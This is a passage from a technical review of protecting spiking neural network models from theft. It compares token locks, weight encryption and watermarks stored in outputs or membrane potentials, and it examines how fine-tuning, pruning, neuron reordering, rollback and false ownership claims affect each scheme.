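Anyone who has a SpikeTimer model and its token can use the model fully. The owner cannot cancel a leaked token, because the token check is built into the model and runs offline. The owner can train a new version with a different token, but the old token will still work on stolen copies of the old version.

Yang and colleagues also propose giving each user a different authorised slice. In their experiment, all users share the same token pattern and differ only in its timing, so one user can impersonate another by moving the token to that user's slice. Giving each user a separate pattern would prevent this and could show who leaked a token, though short slices would still limit the number of users.

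The token is especially hard to hide in a device with its own camera. The device has to add the token to every recording before the network processes the recording, so it must store the token or a program that generates it. A thief who copies the device's entire memory would get both the model and the token. SNNGX has the same problem with its key, but it requires the key to be kept in a separate secure memory.

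An authorised user can also copy a SpikeTimer model through queries. The user adds the token to each recording, receives a correct label, and trains a surrogate model on the original recordings paired with these labels. The surrogate then classifies ordinary recordings without needing the token. Yang and colleagues mention model extraction as a threat but do not test it with a valid token. SpikeTimer should prevent outsiders from copying the model this way, because without the token they would receive mostly misleading labels.

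SNNGX has no effect on copying through queries, because the chip gives its normal answers to whoever holds the device.

### What each scheme protects

SNNGX protects weights at rest in a chip's memory, while SpikeTimer protects both the model file and the service that runs it:

| What the thief has | SNNGX | SpikeTimer |
|---|---|---|
| The stored weights, but no secret | Accuracy of 9% to 49% in tests | Accuracy of 3% to 16% in tests |
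| Query access, but no secret | No protection | Mostly wrong labels |
| Query access as a paying customer | No protection | No protection |
| The stored weights and labelled data for the same task | Not tested; similar schemes often fail | Not tested; similar locks have failed with enough data |
| The stored weights and the secret | Full use of the model | Full use of the model |

SNNGX's key restores the original model exactly, so legitimate users lose no accuracy. But SNNGX needs a chip with decryption circuits, and it does not protect an unencrypted copy on the developer's computer. SpikeTimer works on any hardware that can run the network, and every copy of the file includes the lock. An owner could also combine the two by flipping sign bits in a model that already requires a token. A thief who read the chip would then need both the key and the token, or enough data to retrain the model.

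Active protection can prevent a loss that a watermark can only help to prove. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a watermarked N-MNIST model was 98.35% accurate for authorised and unauthorised users alike. An owner who relies on a watermark must also find the stolen copy, get enough access to test it and have a legal right to enforce.

Active protection helps the owner less once it has failed. If a thief obtains the SNNGX key and uses the repaired weights unchanged, the owner can still compare them with the original weights. If a SpikeTimer copy still reacts to the secret token, the reaction could be used as evidence, much like a backdoor trigger used as a watermark. But a surrogate model trained on a customer's queries doesn't contain the original weights and probably won't react to the token.

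## Watermarks checked through the model's outputs

An owner who can only query a suspected copy needs a watermark that shows in the copy's answers. In 2024, Poursiami and colleagues adapted two such methods from conventional networks to spiking ones. In both, the owner trains the model to give chosen labels to a set of secret inputs, called keys. To check a suspected copy, the owner submits the keys and counts the answers that differ from the chosen labels.

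### Moving the boundary around a few images

The boundary method comes from Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*. Ordinary images make poor keys because every good classifier labels them correctly. Le Merrer and colleagues therefore use images that lie close to the boundary between two classes, where models are more likely to disagree:

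1. Alter each pixel of some correctly classified images by a small amount ε, in the direction that increases the model's error. This is the Papernot attack's single step, except that the owner uses the correct labels.
2. Choose equal numbers of altered images that the model now gets wrong ("true adversaries") and that it still gets right ("false adversaries").
3. Fine-tune the model until it gives the correct label for all of them.

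The true adversaries push the boundary outwards to their other side, and the false adversaries keep it from moving much elsewhere. The marked model then correctly labels images that previously fooled it, and the owner hopes that these images still fool other models.

Poursiami and colleagues use ten keys of each type.

### Getting a gradient through random spikes

Step 1 needs the gradient of the error with respect to each pixel. In a spiking network with rate encoding, the encoder converts pixels to spikes through random draws, which have no derivative. Adding ε to the spikes would not work either, because a spike can only be 0 or 1.

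Poursiami and colleagues get around this by treating a pixel as the average of its spikes over the 25 time steps. A spike reaches a first-layer neuron's membrane potential through a weight, so that weight is the derivative of the potential with respect to the input. The program uses surrogate gradients to work back from the error to the first-layer potentials, adds up the results over all time steps, and multiplies by the weights:

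sign(∇L for the pixels) ≈ sign(Wᵀ × sum over time of ∇L for the first-layer potentials)

Suppose a pixel feeds three neurons with weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the summed gradients for these neurons are 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2. Multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding the products gives 0.15 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.05. The method uses only the sign of this result, which is positive, so it adds ε to the pixel.

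*Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) derived this rule for convolutional networks, where the first layer's filter, rotated by 180 degrees, replaces Wᵀ. Poursiami and colleagues extended it to fully connected networks. A network with direct encoding would not need the approximation, because its gradient can flow back to the pixels.

Each finished key is an ordinary image, which the encoder converts into new random spikes at every query. Because the keys are deliberately placed near a decision boundary, this randomness can change their labels from one query to the next.

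### Teaching the model answers to abstract images

The trigger method needs no gradients with respect to the input. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) took 100 abstract pictures, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and added two of them to every batch of training images. The trained model gave the assigned label for all 100. Poursiami and colleagues use 50 abstract patterns with random digit labels, and the rate encoder turns these patterns into spikes as it does any other image.

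Le Merrer and colleagues had rejected a similar idea because they expected arbitrary labels on arbitrary examples to damage the classifier. Abstract pictures seem to avoid this problem. Adi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was 93.81% accurate with the watermark and 93.42% without it. Poursiami and colleagues suggest that such patterns lie far from the real data, so the model's outputs for them can change without affecting its outputs for real images.

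Adi and colleagues found that triggers survive fine-tuning better when they are included from the start of training than when they are added to a trained model. They also embedded a second set of triggers in a marked model, as a rival claimant might. Fine-tuning then mostly removed the new set but not the original.

Keys revealed in a dispute can't be relied on again, because anyone who sees them can retrain the model to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues suggest embedding several sets of keys and revealing one set at a time, but each extra set takes up some of the model's capacity. They also sketch a cryptographic proof that would let the owner demonstrate a match without revealing the remaining keys.

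### How many mismatches an owner can accept

A thief may have altered the model, so the owner has to tolerate some mismatches. The test that Poursiami and colleagues take from Le Merrer and colleagues assumes that an unmarked model matches each key with probability ½, like a coin flip. With K keys, the probability of at most m mismatches is then

P = 2^(−K) × [C(K, 0) + C(K, 1) + … + C(K, m)]

where C(K, z) is the number of ways to choose z keys out of K. The owner wants P to be below 0.05:

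| Keys | Mismatches, at most | Probability for a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 18 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 19 | 0.059 |

A suspect model counts as marked if it has fewer than 6 mismatches on 20 boundary keys, or fewer than 19 on 50 triggers. An unaltered copy has far fewer mismatches than these limits allow. Coin flips would match all 20 boundary keys about once in a million attempts.

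These limits are rather loose for an accusation of theft. Even if the coin-flip assumption is right, an owner who runs the 20-key test on 50 products that were not copied from its model should expect about one false match.

### Whether a coin flip is the right comparison

MNIST has ten classes, so a model guessing at random would match only one key in ten. Le Merrer and colleagues chose ½ because they assume a key lies so close to a boundary that only the two classes on either side are plausible.

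For the boundary method, the true figure could well be higher than ½. The expected labels are the correct ones, which is what any competitor's classifier is also trained to produce. Half of the keys did not even fool the owner's original model. The chance of a false accusation rises steeply with the share of keys that an innocent model gets right:

| Chance of matching each key | Chance of fewer than 6 mismatches in 20 |
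|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 2.1% |
| 65% | 25% |
| 80% | 80% |

Poursiami and colleagues tested one innocent network of each kind, with a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. The spiking network had 11 mismatches, but the conventional one had only 7, so it matched 13 of the 20 keys. Two more matches would have led to a false accusation. Twenty coin flips would give 7 or fewer mismatches 13% of the time, so this result doesn't disprove the assumption, but it doesn't show that false positives are unlikely either. The original, unmarked models had 10 mismatches because the method selects ten keys that they get wrong and ten that they get right.

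A larger ε makes the keys harder for unmarked models to label correctly. In Le Merrer and colleagues' tests with 100 keys, some unmarked models passed as marked when ε was 0.025 or 0.1, but none did at 0.5. Poursiami and colleagues do not report the ε of their keys. A competitor's model trained to resist adversarial examples might still match most of the keys, since such training also teaches a model to label altered images correctly.

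An owner could test the keys on many independently trained models instead of assuming a figure. Riaño and colleagues do something similar for their own watermark. They try random keys on watermarked and unwatermarked models, then set the passing score just above the highest score that occurs by chance.

In the trigger method, the owner draws the labels at random, so a model that was never trained on them matches each with probability 1/10, even if it favours some classes. Adi and colleagues' unmarked models matched 7% of the triggers with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. Poursiami and colleagues' unmarked and innocent models had between 44 and 48 mismatches out of 50, where 45 would be expected.

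The coin-flip rule is therefore much stricter than necessary for triggers. It requires at least 32 matches out of 50, although an unmarked model would reach at least 10 only 2.5% of the time. This protects innocent competitors from false accusations, but it also means the owner misses some copies that still carry clear traces of the mark.

### What happened on MNIST

To attack the marked networks, Poursiami and colleagues fine-tuned each one on 1,000 images from the MNIST test set, or on adversarial versions of those images, and measured accuracy on the other 9,000. Each cell gives the accuracy and the number of mismatches:

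| Model | Boundary, conventional | Boundary, spiking | Trigger, conventional | Trigger, spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before marking | 98.21%, 10 | 96.75%, 10 | 98.21%, 45 | 96.75%, 45 |
| Marked | 97.37%, 0 | 90.12%, 1 | 98.12%, 0 | 95.03%, 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98.12%, 3 | 94.26%, 6 | 97.89%, 0 | 94.01%, 0 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, ε = 0.1 | 97.30%, 2 | 94.01%, 1 | 96.19%, 16 | 93.87%, 36 |
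| Adversarial fine-tuning, ε = 0.2 | 96.51%, 3 | 93.31%, 8 | 94.42%, 23 | 94.08%, 46 |

The boundary mark raised the spiking network's error rate by 6.63 percentage points, from 3.25% to 9.88%, and the conventional network's by only 0.84 points. Noise may be part of the reason, because the spiking network has to get nearly all of a key's random versions right to answer it reliably, which may mean moving the boundary further. The fine-tuning could also have been too aggressive, since a little more training on ordinary digits recovered most of the lost accuracy.

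That recovery makes the boundary mark a poor choice for a spiking network. A thief who fine-tunes the model on 1,000 labelled digits raises its accuracy from 90.12% to 94.26% and also removes the mark, perhaps without knowing it existed. However, the model failed the test by a single mismatch, and with rate encoding, repeating the queries might have changed the count. An owner could reduce this noise as an extraction attacker does, by submitting each key several times and taking the majority answer.

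Adversarial fine-tuning with an ε of 0.1 did less damage to the boundary mark than ordinary fine-tuning, leaving only one mismatch. This makes sense if the attacker gives the altered images their correct labels, because the owner did the same to embed the mark. At an ε of 0.2, though, the mismatches rose to eight.

The trigger mark lowered the spiking network's score by 1.72 points and survived ordinary fine-tuning with no mismatches. Adversarial fine-tuning was much more effective at removing it. By the coin-flip rule, the spiking network lost the mark at both strengths, while the conventional network lost it only at 0.2.

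With the one-in-ten figure, the results look better for the owner. The spiking network with 36 mismatches still matched 14 triggers, which would happen by chance about once in 3,500 attempts. The conventional network with 23 mismatches matched 27, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion attempts. Only the spiking network at an ε of 0.2, with four matches, had no detectable trace of the watermark left. The watermark was still easier to remove from the spiking network, but removing it took a stronger attack than the published verdicts suggest.

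Poursiami and colleagues suggest that spiking networks are easier to overwrite because they spread information over many time steps, which gives fine-tuning more ways to change them. Le Merrer and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they fine-tuned three conventional networks on 1,000 adversarial images, the recurrent network, which also carries information from step to step, lost 37 of 100 keys, while the other two lost 28 and 18. Neither study isolated the effect of time.

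### Why pruning ruined the spiking network first

To test pruning, Poursiami and colleagues removed either the smallest weights or randomly chosen ones, and increased the share until the boundary mark failed the test:

| Weights removed | Conventional: share removed, remaining accuracy | Spiking: share removed, remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 80%, 96.63% | 75%, 61.36% |
| At random | 45%, 91.21% | 50%, 58.12% |

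A thief could therefore prune the mark out of the conventional network and keep a working model, but the spiking network was nearly useless by the time its mark was gone. With the trigger mark, both kinds of network became useless before the mark was removed.

The watermark disappeared at about the same level of pruning in both networks, so it was no more robust in the spiking one. However, the spiking network needed more of its weights to classify digits. Poursiami and colleagues give two conflicting explanations. One is that spiking networks represent information redundantly, but a redundant network should lose accuracy later, not sooner. The other, that a spiking network has fewer weights to spare, fits the results better.

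The firing threshold may explain this. The neurons in this experiment have a leak factor of 0.7. If the threshold is 1, a neuron with a constant input of 0.32 fires at steps 8 and 17. If pruning removes a few small weights and lowers the input to 0.29, the potential levels off at 0.29 ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.97, so the neuron never fires. The same change would barely affect the output of the conventional network's neurons, which respond smoothly. Poursiami and colleagues did not measure how many neurons stopped firing.

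Conventional networks can behave in the same way. Le Merrer and colleagues pruned one with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, like those in the 2024 study. After they removed the smallest 80% of its weights, its accuracy fell to 87.7%, but it lost only 24 of its 100 keys and still passed the test. The contrast that Poursiami and colleagues found may therefore depend on how they trained their networks as much as on the spikes.

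### Event data and later designs

The 2024 study used one easy data set and one small, fully connected architecture, and it reports one result for each condition. The 6.63-point loss is too large to be explained by chance variation among test images, but another training run or a gentler way of embedding the mark might give a different figure. The study also did not test event data or whether either mark survives copying through queries.

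Yang and colleagues later tried the trigger method on event recordings, as a comparison for SpikeTimer. The cost in accuracy was larger on the harder data sets:

| Data set | Unmarked | With trigger watermark |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.21% | 98.35% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 81.12% | 79.23% |
| DVS128 Gesture | 93.68% | 90.42% |

Yang and colleagues do not report how many triggers these models matched or whether fine-tuning or pruning removed the watermark. The experiment therefore shows how the watermark affects performance on event data, but not whether it works on that data. The boundary method would need a new way to make keys for event data, just as extraction attacks would need new rules for making queries.

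Checking a finished product for a watermark could also be awkward. If a device takes its input only from a built-in event camera, the model's owner cannot submit a file and would have to play the triggers on a screen in front of the camera. The recording would differ a little each time, so the model would have to recognise imperfect versions of its triggers.

Few other output watermarks for spiking networks exist. In August 2026, Riaño and colleagues knew of only two earlier works on watermarking such networks, the 2024 study and SpikeTimer, which is mainly a lock. They adapted the trigger method to a small spiking language model by teaching it a fixed continuation of a secret prompt. The model reproduced all 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the continuation.

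Their own system, MeMark, includes an optional output watermark that stores a string of bits instead of a yes or no. The owner assigns two possible outputs to each bit and trains the model to score one higher than the other when it receives a secret input. The output with the higher score gives the bit's value. In the small language model, all 32 bits survived the removal of 90% of the weights. When Riaño and colleagues followed this pruning with 250 steps of fine-tuning, at most one bit was wrong.

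This version requires access to the scores. A variant for services that return only the chosen word or label is less reliable. One query to a language model recovered 24 of 32 bits, and repeating the query did not recover more. Wrong keys recovered no bits. A thief can remove either version of the watermark by replacing the model's output layer.

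## Watermarks stored in membrane potentials

Reusing a spiking network for a new task normally means replacing its output layer, because that layer has one neuron for each of the old classes. The 2024 watermarks depend on that layer's outputs and disappear with it. MeMark, which Riaño and colleagues published in August 2026, stores its main watermark in the membrane potentials of neurons deeper in the network, so the owner needs access to a suspected copy's internal state to check for the watermark.

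### One bit per neuron

The owner draws three things at random, which together form the key:

- a secret input, such as 64 random tokens for the language model SpikeGPT or an image of pure noise for a vision model
- a list of places in the network, each consisting of a layer, a neuron and a time step
- a string of bits, one for each place.

When the network receives the secret input, the neuron's potential at that time step should reach the threshold if the bit is 1 and stay below it if the bit is 0. The neuron from the earlier examples, with a threshold of 1, has potentials of 0.78 at step 2 and 1.141 at step 3, so these steps would store the bits 0 and 1. MeMark uses the potential just before the neuron fires and resets.

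To embed the watermark, the owner fine-tunes the finished model until the chosen potentials lie on the right sides of their thresholds. For a potential v and a threshold θ, the training program calculates a scaled distance and a loss:

m = (v − θ) ÷ 0.5

loss = −ln σ(m) for a bit of 1, or −ln(1 − σ(m)) for a bit of 0

Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If the bit should be 1 and the threshold is 1, this gives:

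| Potential | Loss | Upward pull on the potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| 1.141 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The pull continues above the threshold, which gives the bit a safety margin. The program averages this loss over all the bits, then adds the ordinary task error and a penalty for outputs that differ from the unmarked model's.

To check a suspected copy, the owner runs the secret input through it, compares each chosen potential with its threshold, and counts the bits that match.

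Training on the spikes instead of the potentials does not work. In Riaño and colleagues' test, it left the bit error rate (BER) around 0.5, as if there were no watermark, whereas training on the potentials reduced it to 0. They explain that a spike shows only whether the potential crossed the threshold, not how far away it was. A surrogate gradient supplies some of that information, but it is weakest far from the threshold, where it is needed most. The loss on the potential produces a larger gradient the further the neuron is from its target.

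### How strict the pass mark is

The largest test used SpikeGPT, which has 215.4 million parameters. Riaño and colleagues made 20 watermarked versions of the model, each with its own 64-bit key. They used the first five to choose how long to train and where to set the pass mark. After 2,000 training steps, the weakest of the five matched 59 bits, and more training did not improve it. No wrong key matched more than 50 bits in these trials, so they set the pass mark at 51.

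All 20 genuine keys then passed, with 55 to 62 matching bits. Riaño and colleagues also tried 30,000 new random keys on the 20 marked models and one unmarked model, and none passed. The watermark had no measurable effect on performance. The marked models had an average loss of 5.051, compared with 5.055 for models that had the same amount of extra training without a watermark.

A coin flip was a doubtful comparison for the boundary watermark of 2024, but it is exact here. Whatever the potentials in an unmarked model are, a randomly drawn bit has a one-in-two chance of matching. The probability of at least 51 matches is

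P = 2^(−64) × [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, 13)] ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−7)

or about one in a million. The 2024 tests accepted a probability of up to 5%.

This calculation is stronger evidence than the experiment. It gives a random key tested on 21 models at most a 0.002% chance of passing on any of them, so on average fewer than one of the 30,000 keys should pass. None passed in the experiment, which shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.010%. However, the calculation assumes that the claimant drew the bits at random.

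### What ordinary changes do to the watermark

These are the results for the 20 SpikeGPT models:

| Change | Matching bits, average | Range | Keys that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 55–62 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning, 200 steps | 58.3 | 53–61 | 20 |
| Pruning 90% of weights | 59.4 | 55–62 | 20 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 59.4 | 55–62 | 20 |
| New output layer | 59.4 | 55–62 | 20 |

The result for the output layer follows from the design, because replacing that layer changes nothing in the layers before it. The replacement also raised the BER of MeMark's optional output watermark to 0.507, erasing it. A thief reusing the network would probably also fine-tune the remaining layers for the new task. Riaño and colleagues tested this on a small recurrent network with 0.97 million parameters and a 32-bit key. The watermark changed during the first updates but was free of errors again by step 200.

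Pruning was no use to a thief, because it raised SpikeGPT's loss from about 5 to 46.2, far above the 10.8 of a model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability. It is odd that such destructive pruning changed none of the 1,280 bits, and Riaño and colleagues do not explain why.

Fine-tuning is the most realistic threat in the table, but the simulated thief trained for only 200 steps, compared with the 2,000 the owner used to embed the watermark. Those 200 steps still brought the weakest key within two bits of the pass mark. When the owner had trained for only 1,200 steps, one key fell from 53 bits to 45 and failed. The small recurrent network kept all its bits through 400 steps of fine-tuning, but nobody has reported how SpikeGPT's watermark holds up after thousands.

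A thief can also alter the neurons. Doubling the firing threshold throughout the recurrent network caused errors in only 0.3% of the watermark bits, while quadrupling it raised that to 36.6%. But quadrupling it also increased the loss by 1.36, so the thief would have to repair the model afterwards.

The method also worked on six small vision models. Five stored all their bits correctly, and the sixth, a transformer called QKFormer, got one of 16 wrong. The two transformers in the group each needed 3,000 training steps, compared with 200 to 800 for the other models. Most of the six had 16-bit keys, which are too short for a confident accusation when an owner tests many products, because a random key matches all 16 bits about once in 65,000 attempts.

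### Comparison with earlier watermarks

Riaño and colleagues adapted four earlier watermarking methods to the recurrent network. *DICTION* (2022) and DeepSigns store bits in the activations of a conventional network, and a method by Uchida and colleagues stores them in the weights. The fourth is the trigger watermark of 2024.

| Method | Where the mark is | Bits wrong with the secret input | Final loss |
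|---|---|---|---|
| MeMark | Membrane potentials | 0% | 2.413 |
| DICTION | Activations | 0% | 2.428 |
| DeepSigns | Activations | 0% | 2.447 |
| Uchida | Weights | 9.4% (needs no input) | 2.413 |
| Trigger watermark | Output | All 16 tokens correct | 2.284 |

MeMark's advantage over DICTION is mainly practical. DICTION needs a trained decoder to turn activations into bits, and for this network the decoder had 917,504 weights, almost as many as the network itself. MeMark uses thresholds already in the model. Both methods raised the small network's loss by more than 0.2, and the trigger watermark did less damage. The lack of measurable harm to SpikeGPT may not carry over to the small networks that fit on most neuromorphic chips.

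A good watermark should also be invisible without the secret input. Riaño and colleagues measured this by averaging the share of 1 bits and the share of 0 bits that the network matched on other inputs, so a score of 0.5 means that the watermark did not leak. MeMark scored 0.516 and DICTION 0.575. MeMark's score was low partly because only 4.8% of the chosen potentials reached their thresholds on unrelated inputs, so the network matched nearly all the 0 bits and almost none of the 1 bits.

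### Hiding the mark by reordering neurons

A thief can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the network's outputs, but a MeMark key identifies neurons by number. If neuron 5 becomes neuron 90, the owner reads the wrong potential.

Reordering the neurons reduced the average match in SpikeGPT from 59.4 bits to 32.6, the level expected from a random key. None of the 20 keys passed. The attack needs no training data and does not reduce the stolen model's accuracy.

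The mark is still there, however, and the owner can recover it by feeding ordinary inputs to the suspected copy and the marked release, then pairing the neurons that respond most alike. On the recurrent network, matching 128 channels took about 13 seconds and recovered every bit. In SpikeGPT, realignment restored the original scores for all 20 keys. Applying it to an unrelated model left the BER at 0.531, so it does not create a watermark where there was none. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) had proposed this kind of repair for conventional networks in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*.

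Thieves can also add neurons to a stolen model. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) inserted dummy neurons whose effects cancel out, after which nine published watermarks could be verified no better than chance. They could recover the marks only by comparing the altered model with the original marked one. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) later removed such neurons from conventional image networks without the original.

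MeMark's owner already has the marked release. When Riaño and colleagues duplicated every channel, halved the outgoing weights and shuffled the result, realignment again recovered all the watermark bits. They did not test dummy neurons that cancel each other out.

They tested an attacker who retrains the network to make its neurons respond alike, which should make them harder to pair. The owner still paired 98.4% of them correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 82.8%, so the attack was probably too weak to show how robust realignment is. Even after fine-tuning, only one bit in 32 was wrong.

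### Attacks aimed at the watermark

An attacker who knows how MeMark works but lacks the key could try to guess which potentials it uses. Riaño and colleagues ranked all 32,768 potentials in the recurrent network by how unusual they looked. The 512 most unusual included one of the 32 marked potentials. Picking 512 at random would find one about half the time or slightly less, so the ranking helped little.

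The attack works better when it targets every potential. The attacker feeds random tokens to the network and trains all its potentials towards their thresholds, while continuing to train on the normal task. After 250 steps, an average of 6.25% of the membrane bits were wrong, and the loss had risen by only 0.037. All four models in the test still passed, but under a looser rule that required at least 22 of 32 bits to match in both the membrane and the output watermark. Random bits would match at least 22 of 32 in a given watermark about 2.5% of the time. The same error rate in SpikeGPT would flip about four of 64 bits, which would leave the weakest key right at the pass mark of 51.

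In the partial-leak test, the attacker knew the secret input and some of the key's bits and their places. The attacker flipped every leaked bit and left the others unchanged. A 64-bit key fails once 14 bits are wrong, so a leak of less than a quarter of the key would be enough to defeat it.

The most effective attack is *rollback*. The attacker compares the marked model with a related model, finds the weights that differ most, and restores them to their values in the related model. Riaño and colleagues took a public model, trained it privately for 400 steps and then marked it. The table shows averages over five keys:

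| Model used for comparison | Weights restored | Membrane bits wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the attack) | | 11.9% | 4.428 |
| Public starting model | 1% | 16.9% | 4.593 |
| Public starting model | 5% | 20.6% | 4.914 |
| Similar model trained on different data | 1% | 21.9% | 4.414 |
| Similar model trained on the same data | 1% | 24.4% | 4.425 |
| Exact model before marking | 0.1% | 25.0% | 4.430 |
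| Exact model before marking | 1% | 28.7% | 4.433 |

The exact unmarked model helps an attacker most because it differs from the marked one only by the changes that embedded the watermark. Riaño and colleagues therefore tell owners to keep the unmarked model secret.

The results for similar models are also worrying, because an attacker can make one by training the public model on other data. Under the 51-of-64 rule, a key fails if more than 20.3% of its bits are wrong. After rollback, the average error exceeds this for both similar models, though the paper does not report how many keys passed. The attack did not harm the marked model's performance. Under the 22-of-32 rule, the membrane bits would still pass on average in every row. Owners who train a network from scratch are safer, because attackers have no public starting model to use.

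### Choosing a key that already fits

The pass mark protects an innocent developer only if the claimant chose the key without seeing the developer's model. A dishonest claimant with a copy of the model can feed it any input, record whether each potential is above its threshold, and present the locations and resulting bits as a "key".

Riaño and colleagues tried this on an unmarked recurrent network:

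| What the claimant fits to the model | Membrane bits matched | Output bits matched |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random key) | 13 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Secret input | 18 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Places and bits | 32 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Input, places, bits and output tokens | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

The fitted key matches perfectly, which is better than any of the genuine SpikeGPT keys. A higher pass mark would therefore not help.

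The remedy is the timestamped record that the owner registers before release, called a *commitment*:

c = H(key, owner's identity, name of the release, H(model file))

H is SHA-256, a standard function that turns data of any length into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from c or find a different key that gives the same c. The owner sends c to an independent timestamping service and keeps the key secret. In a dispute, the owner reveals the key, and the verifier recalculates c, checks its timestamp and tests the key on the suspected copy.

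A key fitted to a published model will be dated later than the model, but an earlier date does not prove that the claimant drew the key honestly. Because so few potentials reach their thresholds on unrelated inputs, a claimant could register a key of 64 zeros and wait for a model to claim. If other networks are as quiet as the recurrent one, this key would match about 61 bits in almost any of them. Riaño and colleagues do not test such a key. A verifier could expose it by trying other inputs, since a genuine watermark should appear only with the secret input. Having the timestamping service draw the bits would be safer still.

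Registering many honest keys is another way to cheat. With about 740,000 random keys, a claimant has an even chance that at least one will pass on a given innocent model. Each key takes up only 1.6 KB, so storing them all would take about 1.2 GB. The verifier needs to know how many keys a claimant has registered and raise the pass mark accordingly.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that early registration also fails to protect output watermarks. Their accuser registers adversarial examples that fool most models trained for the same task, including models that do not exist yet. An innocent CIFAR-10 classifier matched 94.3% of these false triggers, against a pass mark of 29%. Amazon's face-analysis service matched 68.4%, against a pass mark of 42.4%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models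 and reject any claim that would also show those models to be stolen. The same check would catch the key with 64 zeros.

The attack is harder to transfer to membrane potentials because neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in a separately trained network. But neurons do correspond across networks fine-tuned from the same public model, so a claimant could fit a key to that model, register it, and later accuse everyone who builds on the model. The verifier should therefore also test the key on the public model, where a genuine watermark would be absent.

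### When two claims pass

A thief can embed and register a second watermark. Riaño and colleagues found that this does not erase the first one, so both keys pass and no one can tell from the model which came first. They therefore rely on the dates of the commitments. *DAWN* (2019), an earlier watermark for conventional models, likewise treats the model with the first published commitment as the original. *EmbTracker* (2026) would have a trusted authority compare the dates.

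*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) treats the watermark evidence as inconclusive if two claims pass, even if one has an earlier date, and tells the auditor to also check training records, licences and signed files. This is better than relying on dates, because a date proves only when someone registered a key, and training records are harder to invent than a key.

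*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) checks which party can produce the original, unwatermarked model. For MeMark, that file makes rollback most effective, so an owner could show it to a court's expert in confidence but should not give it to the opponent.

Dates help only owners who registered in time. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp.

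### Whether anyone could read the potentials on a chip

If the owner can get the suspected model's file, they can check it for the watermark without a neuromorphic chip. Riaño and colleagues checked SpikeGPT on a desktop graphics card in 2.59 seconds, including loading the model. The key uses only 64 of the nearly 1.8 million potentials that the model produces for a 256-token input.

Yan and colleagues expect an owner to collect evidence through queries first and then gain access to the model through law enforcement. This may be difficult with MeMark, because a thief who replaces the output layer also removes the output watermark. The owner would then need another reason for suspicion to obtain an order.

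If the model exists only on a chip, the verifier has to read the watermark there, but can do so from the spikes alone, without measuring the membrane potentials. A neuron fires exactly when its potential reaches the threshold, so whether it spikes at the chosen time step gives the watermark bit. In the SpikeGPT tests, spikes and potentials always gave the same bits.

Several research chips can already report this information:

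- **Loihi.** Intel's first Loihi chip has software probes for spikes and potentials, according to *Event-based attention and tracking on neuromorphic hardware* (2019). *Solving a steady-state PDE using spiking networks and neuromorphic hardware* (2020) found that the number of probes is limited and that continuous reading slows the chip dramatically.
- **Loihi 2.** *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) counts 992 spike counters per chip, far more than a 64-bit key needs. They slow the network too, but this hardly matters for a single test.
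- **Speck.** Sinabs' *How To Leak The Neurons On The Devkit*, a guide to software for SynSense's Speck chip, shows a computer requesting the potentials of individual neurons from a development kit.
- **BrainScaleS.** This is a family of analogue research systems. The first version can record only 12 potentials at once per wafer module, according to *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023), so a 64-bit key would take at least six runs. Electronic Visions' *class calix.hagen.neuron_helpers.CADCReadNeurons* documents a software function for the second version that returns the potentials of all neurons.

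The main difficulty with reading potentials directly is timing, because MeMark uses the value just before the neuron resets. If the neuron from the earlier examples reaches 1.141, fires and subtracts its threshold, a reading taken a moment later gives 0.141, and the verifier records a 0 instead of a 1. Recording spikes avoids this mistake. On an analogue chip, noise could also push a potential near the threshold to the wrong side, so the verifier would have to repeat the test.

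These tools come with research systems and development kits, and the maker of a finished product can disable them. The verifier would then need the maker's cooperation, a court order, or local electromagnetic measurement, which has so far worked on an FPGA. Nobody seems to have checked a MeMark watermark on a neuromorphic chip.

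## Proving ownership of a copy made through queries

An attacker trains a surrogate model on the target's answers without copying its weights, so a watermark can reach the surrogate only through those answers. Riaño and colleagues tested whether MeMark's watermark transfers this way. After 1,500 training steps on a watermarked model's ordinary outputs, their student model did the task almost as well as its teacher, with a loss of 2.447 against 2.442. But the watermark's bit error rate in the student was 0.531 in the membrane potentials and 0.438 at the output. That is 17 and 14 wrong bits in a 32-bit key, while random guessing would average 16.

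The student could not learn the membrane watermark, because a model's outputs on normal inputs do not show whether a particular neuron is above or below its threshold on the secret input. The output watermark appears only in response to the secret input, which the student never saw. Riaño and colleagues therefore claim only that MeMark can identify modified versions of a released checkpoint, not students trained on its outputs.

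### Why the copy misses the secret response

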